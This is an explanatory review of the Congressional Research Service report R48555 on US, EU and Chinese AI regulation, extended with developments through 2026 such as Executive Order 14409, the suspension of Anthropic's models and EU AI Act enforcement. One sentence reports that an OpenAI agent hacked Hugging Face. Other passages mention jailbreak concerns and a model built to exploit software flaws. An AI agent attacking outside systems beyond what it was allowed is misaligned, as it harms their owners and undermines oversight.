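# The Congressional Research Service report "Regulating Artificial Intelligence: U.S. and International Approaches and Considerations for Congress"

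## What the report is, who wrote it and how it frames the question

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* surveys how the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China regulate artificial intelligence (AI), then presents options for the US Congress. The report, numbered R48555 and dated 4 June 2025, has 27 pages and 170 footnotes. Its only named author is Laurie Harris, an analyst in science and technology policy. Its central finding about the United States is that Congress had given no federal agency broad authority over the development or use of AI.

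The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, housed in the Library of Congress and serving the members and committees of both chambers. Its analysts describe what Congress could do and the arguments for and against each option, but do not recommend any. Federal law requires CRS to avoid partisan bias, and an analyst who endorsed a bill would be of little use to members who opposed it. This is why R48555 repeatedly uses the phrase "Congress might consider". Harris's own judgement shows mostly in the choice of material.

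On the last page, CRS warns readers not to rely on the report for anything beyond public understanding of what CRS has told members of Congress. A company that wants to know its duties under a law the report surveys has to read the law itself.

Harris had written two earlier overviews. Harris's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), number R46795, covered the technology, research funding, the workforce, standards and ethics in 43 pages, with no heading on regulation. Harris's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), number R47644, was a 12-page update with about two pages on whether and how to regulate. R48555, from 2025, is entirely about that question. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of selected CRS products on AI dated 20 November 2026, still includes R48555 but omits both predecessors. Judging by their titles, the newer written products on the list cover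 narrower matters, such as chatbots as companions or antitrust law, so R48555 has no obvious successor.

### Defining AI

Harris begins by noting that no single definition of AI is widely accepted, then quotes two. The first comes from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which organizes federal AI research, and is now in title 15, section 9401 of the U.S. Code (2024). The second comes from the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), as later revised, of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. Both describe a "machine-based system" whose outputs influence an environment. They differ on the following points.

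| | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Current OECD wording |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" |
| What the system does | perceives environments, abstracts them into models by automated analysis, uses the models to formulate options | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus content |
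| Environment | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" |
| Change after release | no mention | systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" |

"Content" was added in response to generative AI. A program that writes a poem doesn't make a prediction, recommendation or decision in the everyday sense, although a lawyer could argue that a language model makes predictions because it works by predicting the next word. "Implicit" objectives matter because a system may learn objectives from its training data that nobody wrote down.

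Harris quotes the new wording correctly but makes a small mistake in dating it to March 2024. The OECD Council adopted the wording on 8 November 2023 and revised other parts of the Recommendation on 3 May 2024. March 2024 is the date of an OECD (2024) explanatory memorandum about the definition.

Harris says that lawmakers should define AI broadly enough for the law to keep working as the technology changes, but narrowly enough for people to know whether the law applies to them. Such a definition is hard to write because "AI" covers many techniques and uses, and these change quickly. Harris had given the same criteria in almost the same words in 2021, and had illustrated the difficulty with an example, which R48555 does not do. Some people count software that automates routine office work by fixed rules as AI, while others do not because it does not learn.

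A credit score is a good example. Suppose a bank's program adds 20 points for five years in the same job, subtracts 30 for each missed payment, and refuses anyone with a total below 60. A loan officer may have chosen those numbers from experience, or the bank may have obtained them by logistic regression, a long-established statistical method that uses past loans to estimate how much each fact about a borrower changes the odds of default. Either way, the program applies the same points to the applicant.

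The first sentence of the 2020 Act's definition plausibly covers both versions, since both make decisions to pursue a goal that people set. The second sentence refers to models built by automated analysis, which fits the regression but seems to exclude the loan officer's rules. The OECD definition depends on the verb "infers", and its coverage is less clear.

In Europe, a good deal of money depended on that verb. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same wording as the OECD, and it treats AI systems that determine access to financial services as high-risk, which means they must be assessed before sale and monitored afterwards. A scoring program outside the definition is exempt from these requirements. Bertuzzi (2024), in *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act*, reported for the news service MLex that banks wanted logistic regression left out, while the European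 Commission told member states that it considered the technique AI. In February 2025 the Commission's guidelines were late because its departments disagreed on the point, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*. The guidelines appeared a day after that story, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that they excluded logistic regression.

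The formal version is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), dated 29 July. The Commission excludes programs that run on fixed human-written rules, so the loan officer's table is not AI. It also excludes linear and logistic regression, accepting that these models can infer but holding that they do not go beyond "basic data processing". Long use of a method can be a sign of this. Yet the Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI, although they too consist of knowledge that human experts encoded. They differ because they draw conclusions from the rules by logical inference, and a scoring program with enough interacting rules could come close to that.

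The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, disputes the exclusion of regression. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the passage concerns systems for improving mathematical optimization, and that the Act still covers regression used to make decisions about people. It also calls the age of a method irrelevant. The passage's heading, which is about optimization, gives the ICCL's reading some support, and a wrong score affects a borrower the same way however long banks have used the technique. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

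### The arguments for and against regulation

R48555 attributes the arguments in the debate to "proponents", "opponents" and "other analysts", most of them unnamed. Proponents of broad federal regulation argue that it would help innovation by reducing legal uncertainty for developers and raising public trust. They also want protection against systems that behave dangerously or unpredictably, protection against discrimination, and rules on who is liable when an AI system errs or somebody misuses it. The sourcing for this side is thin. Harris cites a standards body's definition of safety and a February 2025 commentary by Julie Heng for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, on how good rules can bring stability and clarity. The commentary's title, "Moving Beyond the Regulation/Deregulation Trap", suggests that Heng would not side with either camp. The points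 about discrimination and liability have no footnote.

Opponents answer that existing laws and agencies can already deal with the risks, and that it is too early for new rules on a fast-moving, general technology. Harris cites Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation for these arguments, and a Brookings Institution article by Kevin Bryan and Florenta Teodoridis for the objection that compliance burdens small firms most and discourages experiments, including those that might have produced safer systems. Opponents also say that the industry is taking steps to regulate itself, and they fear that the United States could lose its lead over other countries. On the last point, Harris quotes Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which found that China was closing the gap in model performance.

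Some analysts call the choice between regulation and innovation a false dichotomy. They favor a mix of targeted, flexible measures that depend on the technology and its use. Harris presents this view prominently in the summary and the introduction but cites no source for it in either.

Both main camps promise more innovation, so much of their disagreement is about facts, such as whether compliance costs exceed what firms gain from trust and legal certainty, and whether existing laws cover the harms that people worry about. R48555 has no measurements on either question. The AI Index finding shows that China is catching up, but not that American rules would help it do so faster. Harris's later pages on competitiveness even include evidence against the idea that regulation holds a country back, since China has imposed numerous AI regulations and still produced DeepSeek, a startup whose models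 compete with American ones. Harris suggests that government support may have offset the burden of the rules. If so, regulation is only one of several factors that determine which country leads.

Harris also switches between "comprehensive," "broad" and "additional" regulation, which differ in meaning. Someone who wants a new law against deceptive deepfakes but no general AI statute supports additional regulation and opposes comprehensive regulation.

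### Safety, security and innovation

Harris then describes three ways Congress and the President might frame AI policy. One prioritizes safety and tries to prevent risks to people, another focuses on security, and a third aims to speed up innovation, perhaps with voluntary commitments from companies. Policymakers can combine these framings. The choice of framing leaves open which legal instrument to use, and that instrument might apply to the technology itself, to its use across sectors or to its use within one sector.

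R48555 does not define the boundary between safety and security, though the distinction affects which harms get attention. In ordinary usage, safety concerns harm from a system that malfunctions or treats people badly, while security concerns what an adversary could do with the system or to it. A credit model that wrongly rejects qualified applicants from one neighborhood is a problem under the safety framing as Harris describes it. It is hardly a concern under a security framing, and under an innovation framing it may matter mainly because it gives customers a reason to distrust the product. Harris observes that federal attention appeared to be moving from safety under President Biden toward security in President Trump's second term.

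### What lies outside its scope

On its first page, R48555 excludes AI infrastructure and equipment, such as chips and data centers, and the related export controls. CRS covers infrastructure in other products, and its 2026 list has ten on the subject, mostly about data centers. The exclusion is a large one for readers who want the whole of US AI policy, because a government can also influence who builds advanced AI by controlling who gets the chips.

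Harris devotes one sentence to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human goals and values. He writes that the technical challenges remain whatever framing policymakers choose, and that research on them continues. Elsewhere, "alignment" means agreement between the policies of different countries or regulators.

Harris mentions existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, only in a quotation from a September 2024 report by Florence G'sell for Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. G'sell argues that regulation is urgent, that bad regulation may do harm, and that governments still cannot wait for complete information, because by then it may be too late to prevent "existential or unacceptable risk". Harris does not explain the term or say who is worried about it.

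In the first overview, in 2021, Harris recorded that some stakeholders wanted to slow the development and use of AI until research and policy had caught up. R48555 describes proponents of regulation as seeking trust, certainty and protection, but it doesn't mention anyone who wants a slower pace.

### Training computation and FLOP

Some of the rules described in R48555 apply only to models whose training took more than a set number of FLOPs. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Harris quotes a legal definition of the unit in a footnote and then adds that FLOPs measure the "computational capacity and efficiency of AI systems". This is misleading because capacity refers to speed, which engineers state in operations per second and often abbreviate as FLOPS. The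 legal thresholds count the total operations in a training run, however fast the chips were.

For language models the usual estimate is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

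OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, using about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, about thirty times as much. An executive order by President Biden, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which a model with a trillion parameters would reach after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

Many newer models send each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters in use should be counted in the formula. The formula also leaves out the operations added when a model that has learned from text is trained further by trial and error. The total measures the computation used to train a model, so a developer with better data or algorithms can build a more capable one and stay below the same threshold.

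## The report's account of AI rules in the United States

The report's main finding about the United States is that no federal law gives broad regulatory powers over AI. Harris supports this with a count of bills. Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence" since the 115th Congress, which opened in January 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were AI provisions in defense authorization or spending bills, which Congress takes up every year. None of the enacted bills set up broad powers over the development or use of AI or prohibited a use of it.

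The count is rough because it includes bills that mention AI only in passing and leaves out general laws against fraud or discrimination, which apply to AI without naming it. Harris's statement about prohibitions also needs a small qualification. On 19 May 2025, two weeks before the report's date, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. The statement is still defensible because the act bans publishing the images rather than any use of AI as such. But Congress wrote the act partly with AI in mind, and Harris's section on federal laws leaves it out.

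### What the federal statutes do

Harris calls the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 arguably the most expansive of these laws. It wrote into law the American AI Initiative, which President Trump had started by executive order in 2019. It created a White House office to support federal AI work and a committee to coordinate that work across agencies. It also directed science agencies to support research and created a National AI Advisory Committee, which produced more than 30 reports between 2022 and 2024. These provisions place no duties on companies that train or sell AI models.

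Two other laws deal with how agencies use AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 created a center within the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to help agencies adopt AI. The act also required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies, to issue guidance on removing barriers to AI and on finding and reducing discriminatory effects. The Advancing American AI Act, part of the defense authorization for 2023, required OMB to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy, civil liberties and government data. It also requires every agency except the Department of Defense to keep an inventory of its current and planned uses of AI.

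Harris does not explain why Congress has legislated mostly for the government itself. It is probably much easier, because Congress creates and funds the agencies and can give them instructions without first settling which private systems count as AI, who is liable for their errors or which regulator is in charge. The contract rules apply to private suppliers only when they sell to the government. The details of the government's rules also depend on who is President. In April 2025 OMB replaced both of its Biden-era memoranda on AI, one on use and one on purchasing, while the statutes behind them stayed the same.

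By 23 January 2025, federal agencies had reported more than 1,990 current and planned uses of AI. The three largest categories were internal support for an agency's mission, health and medicine, and government services. Agencies had marked 337 of the uses, about one in six, as affecting people's rights or safety, under definitions that OMB has since withdrawn. The total is a poor guide to how much federal work depends on AI, because an entry may be anything from a small pilot to a system that handles a whole program's claims.

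The inventories also have gaps. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on carrying out their existing AI duties. Its website still listed 31 as open in May 2025. The National AI Advisory Committee wanted to narrow the inventories' exceptions for sensitive law enforcement uses and for common commercial products. The law enforcement exception matters more for civil liberties, since people have little chance of learning by other means how the police use AI.

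### Three ways of regulating AI

Harris sorts American proposals by whether they regulate the technology itself, its use across all sectors, or its use within one sector.

The main example of regulating the technology is President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023. It required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Harris describes the subjects of these reports as "model training, testing, and data ownership". "Data ownership" is a mistake, because the order required companies to report who owned and held the model's weights, or parameters, and how they were protected from theft. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, for fear that they could help someone design a pathogen.

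A separate duty applied to owners of large computing clusters, with a threshold of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs would take longer because they use only part of a cluster's theoretical speed.

No known model had reached 10^26 when President Biden signed the order. Harris cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 was "just under" the threshold, but the usual estimate is about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. By May 2025 one model, xAI's Grok 3, had passed 10^26. Harris writes that this kind of rule may be too rigid for a technology that changes quickly, although it can also make accountability more targeted. A fixed threshold is too rigid because it covers more companies every year as computing gets cheaper, including some well behind the leaders.

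Harris's example of a bill on AI use across sectors is the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which was introduced in the 118th Congress (2023–2024) and did not pass. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to require large companies to assess the effects of automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or health care. Companies would have had to try to remove or reduce any harm they found, but the bill would not have banned any use of these systems. The FTC would have published some of the information from the companies' reports.

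The bill covered "automated decision systems" whether or not they counted as AI. Some analysts prefer this approach because it avoids having to define AI. The bill would treat a bank's credit score the same way whether a loan officer or a regression had chosen its points. Critics object that the bill applied only to large companies, because small firms also sell such systems, including to state and local governments. Harris suggests applying the same duties to everyone and giving smaller firms technical or financial help.

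The report's examples of sectoral regulation are bills on finance, elections and health care. Harris gives no arguments for or against this approach, although the House's bipartisan AI task force had endorsed it in December 2024. The two finance bills are weak examples of regulation because neither would itself impose a rule on a bank. One would set up a task force on AI in financial services, and the other would require a strategy against the use of AI in financial crime. One problem with regulating by sector is that a general-purpose chatbot can give medical, legal and financial advice, but no single sectoral regulator is responsible for the underlying model.

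### From Executive Order 14110 to 14409

Much of US policy on AI has come from executive orders, which a new President can quickly revoke. Executive Order 14110 gave more than 50 federal agencies over 100 tasks. It based its reporting requirements for companies on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President direct industry for national defense. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and the reporting requirements ended. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The new order called for a review of everything agencies had done under the old one and for a new AI action plan.

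Harris says the plan was due by 30 July 2025. The order allowed 180 days, and Harris seems to have counted them from the order's publication in the Federal Register. Counting from the day the order was signed gives 22 July, and the White House published the plan on 23 July.

The Biden Administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the institute had voluntary agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 3 June 2025, the day before the date on R48555, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name fits Harris's observation that federal attention was moving away from safety, but Harris's chapter on the United States mentions neither name. The testing continued, and the accounting firm EY notes that on 5 May 2026 the Trump Administration announced agreements with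 several developers for access to unreleased models.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, extended this kind of testing to the security agencies. The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reports in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the White House had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but withdrew it after objections from technology executives and concerns among the President's advisers. The final order gives the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in the earlier draft.

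The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks, which are secret tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can work with the government to select those partners. Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance. The order sets no waiting period before release to the public.

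A capability test measures the danger more directly than a count of training operations, which can miss a model that is good at hacking but was trained efficiently. But a developer can estimate the amount of computation before training starts, and outsiders can often make a fair guess. Under the 2026 order, a developer has to build at least part of the model and then ask the government whether it crosses a secret threshold.

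The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a two-page analysis from July, identifies several gaps in the order. The order does not define "covered frontier model" and provides no new money, although it creates new work, including a clearinghouse at the Treasury for information about software flaws. It also leaves unclear which organizations should do the technical work. The review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. CRS adds that a government collection of sensitive details about models would itself attract attackers.

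Outside experts disagree about which of these gaps matters most. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of commentaries for the Council on Foreign Relations, Matthew Ferren expects the leading US developers to take part, if only to avoid stricter rules later. He worries more that other models will soon have the same abilities, and that operators short of money and staff, such as school districts and water treatment facilities, will not install the fixes in time. Vinh Nguyen considers the definition the hardest part. A model that looks unremarkable when tested alone may become a powerful hacking tool once someone connects it to other software, so a narrow definition would miss it, while a broad one would overload the few people able to do the testing.

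CSIS doubts that the order changes much in practice, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. That is a fair point about access, but the designation process and the NSA's central role are new.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework around the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside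 check, and that there are no established criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposed that federally funded research centers, which do not depend on developers for money, review the assessments.

### The order to suspend access to Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, his Administration imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. The government told the company in a letter to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the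 Commerce Department.

The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source of authority. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about selling chips to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic said the government was worried about "jailbreaks", ways around a model's safeguards, and argued that the weaknesses involved were minor and also found in other companies' models.

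The controls lasted 18 days. The department lifted them on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Access returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment". It also reported that, at the government's request, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers.

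CRS mentions the suspension in one sentence of its July analysis and suggests that Congress consider how it affects companies' willingness to cooperate. A company may share more with the government in the hope of avoiding such a letter, or less for fear of giving officials a reason to send one. Harris's finding about broad authority still holds, since the power Commerce apparently used concerns exports and weapons. But a reader of R48555 would hardly have guessed that the government could take a leading model off the market overnight, partly because the report excludes export controls on AI equipment and contains little about using export law to control models.

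The Administration then returned to voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a White House safety accord. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding. The same day he signed an order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", and he asked Congress to put the new term into law (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An executive order cannot amend a statute, so the 2020 Act's definition of "artificial intelligence" stands unless Congress changes it.

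### State laws

Harris covers state laws in a one-page box. By late April 2025, legislators in at least 48 states and Puerto Rico had introduced more than 1,000 bills that year containing the term AI. Like the federal count, this total makes regulation look more extensive than it is, and Harris says it includes commemorative resolutions.

The box describes laws in three states. California passed two transparency laws in September 2024. One requires developers of generative AI to mark its output digitally, and the other requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Governor Newsom vetoed a third bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models test them before release and let the state's attorney general sue over critical harms, such as attacks with biological weapons. Colorado's SB 24-205, from May 2024, protects consumers against discrimination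 by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. Washington's law only set up a task force to study AI.

Harris notes that in February 2025 a state task force recommended clarifying Colorado's act. In August 2025, the legislature moved the act's starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 to leave time for changes, so companies did not have to comply for more than two years after the governor signed it.

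R48555 does not cover the laws on frontier models that California and New York have passed since its publication. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but does not prescribe particular tests. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn about serious dangers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

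The California and New York laws both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's revoked order. Because the leading developers sell in both states, these laws restore part of what the federal government dropped, unless Congress overrides them.

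## The report's account of the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and international bodies

The EU's AI Act covers the handful of very large models regulated by California's and New York's frontier laws, along with many other systems, from hiring software to customer-service chatbots. Harris gives it more space than any other foreign regime. The act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it, and its duties start in stages.

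### The four risk levels

A company's duties under the act depend mainly on what its system is for. The act bans uses that pose an "unacceptable" risk, such as social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and databases of faces scraped from the internet. Harris leaves out the exceptions to some of these bans. For example, police may use live facial recognition in public places to search for a missing person, under strict conditions.

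High-risk systems are legal but subject to the strictest requirements. They include AI that sorts job applications, assists courts or serves as a safety component in surgical robots. A bank's credit-scoring system is also high-risk if it counts as AI. High-risk systems must be assessed before sale and monitored afterwards. Their suppliers must also manage risks, use data good enough to limit discrimination, document the systems, and make them accurate, robust and secure.

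Transparency duties apply to systems that could deceive people. A chatbot has to make clear that it is a chatbot, and a company that publishes a realistic AI-generated video has to make it identifiable as AI-generated. These duties can apply in addition to those for high-risk systems, as they would for a chatbot that interviews job applicants.

Spam filters and AI in video games fall into the lowest category, for which Harris says the act has no requirements. That is slightly wrong, because Article 4 required every company that supplies or uses AI to make sure its staff understood it well enough. The EU has since weakened this duty through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

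### General-purpose models and the 10^25 threshold

The model behind a chatbot has many uses, so the act's risk levels do not fit it well. The act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Their developers must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training content and comply with EU copyright law.

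Developers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. *Article 51*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

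Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. By the usual estimate, its training took

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations is above the EU threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 in President Biden's revoked order. Its developer would have extra duties in Europe but would not have had to report the model to the US government. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, was very close to this size. A model with 400 billion parameters passes the EU threshold at about 4.2 trillion training tokens and would have passed the American one at about 42 trillion.

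The EU's threshold is more flexible than the American one was. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. It may need to, because numerous models had already passed 10^25 by May 2025, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI that Harris cites.

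### Fines

Harris writes that fines are expected to range from €7.5 million or 1.5% of worldwide annual turnover to €35 million or 7%. The lower percentage should be 1%, according to Article 99 in the text from the Council of the European Union. Harris's wording also suggests that €7.5 million is the smallest possible fine, but all of these figures are maximums for different kinds of offence.

The maximum fine for a large firm is the fixed sum or the percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. A firm with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €70 million for a banned practice, because 7% of its turnover is more than €35 million. The limits for breaking the high-risk or transparency rules are €15 million and 3%, so the same firm could pay up to €30 million. It could pay up to €10 million for giving the authorities misleading information. Harris's figure of 1.5% would make that €15 million.

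For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. A startup with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €700,000 for a banned practice. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps, except for banned practices.

Under a separate article, which Harris does not mention, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, if they break the rules intentionally or negligently.

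### The amended timetable

Harris also gets two starting dates wrong. Most of the transparency duties were due to start in August 2026, a year later than Harris says. Harris gives August 2026 as the date for all high-risk systems. That was right for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, but systems in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, had until August 2027.

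The Digital Omnibus then moved several of the dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

| Rules | Date in R48555 | Act as adopted | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency | mostly August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, with extra time for some existing systems |
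| High-risk uses | August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The extra time is for putting machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and companies with generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The law's preamble attributes the longer delays to unfinished technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. Without standards, a supplier would have had to guess how accurate or robust its system needed to be. Even after the new dates, a high-risk system already on the market is exempt from most of the duties unless its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

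The same amendment added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not sell a system intended for this purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images. Unlike the American TAKE IT DOWN Act, the bans also apply to companies that supply the tools. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that in January the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X, under a different law, over sexualized images made with its Grok tool.

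### Enforcement against model developers

Harris says the AI Office, part of the Commission, advises on the act and monitors its implementation. This understates the office's role, because it enforces the rules on general-purpose models directly. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules did. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, the office can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, require developers to reduce risks and impose fines. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

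The European Commission described technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and said that most of the relevant companies had signed its code of practice, a voluntary document on how to meet the duties. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the office enough permanent experts, and also puts the office in charge of many products that companies build on their own models.

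Days before the office's powers began, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that developers should get their models under control and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

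In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treated incidents at AI labs as the first real test of the EU's rules. In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A request for information is an early step, but a developer that ignores one or answers it misleadingly risks a fine. The United States had no comparable public procedure when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June.

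### Arguments over the AI Act

Some critics of the act say it does too little to protect fundamental rights and want stronger measures to reduce risks. Others say high initial compliance costs and long delays before launch will hinder companies, and they want fewer requirements and lower fines. Supporters of the risk-based approach reply that the danger of an AI system depends on its use, so a spam filter should not face the same rules as a system that screens asylum seekers.

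Harris also reports two possible benefits for European companies. They can follow one law instead of up to 27 national ones, and they can advertise compliance as a sign that customers can trust their products. Harris cites an article by the consulting firm Roland Berger for both benefits, as well as for the costs. The first benefit depends on member states applying the law in the same way and on time, and so far the national authorities' slow start has weakened it.

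Harris cites as evidence of harm that Meta and Apple declined to launch some AI products in the EU because of the act "and related regulations". The companies announced these decisions in June and July 2024, before the act was in force. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, so its decision is weak evidence of harm from the AI Act.

The Omnibus is better evidence for the companies' case. In its preamble, the EU's legislators concede that the burden of compliance was "heavier than expected". But they blame the missing standards and authorities, and they postponed the high-risk requirements rather than abolishing them. Harris had written that the act's effect would depend on how the EU implemented it, and the delay supports that view.

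### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI statute. In a 2023 policy paper, its Conservative government set out five principles for existing regulators to apply within their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

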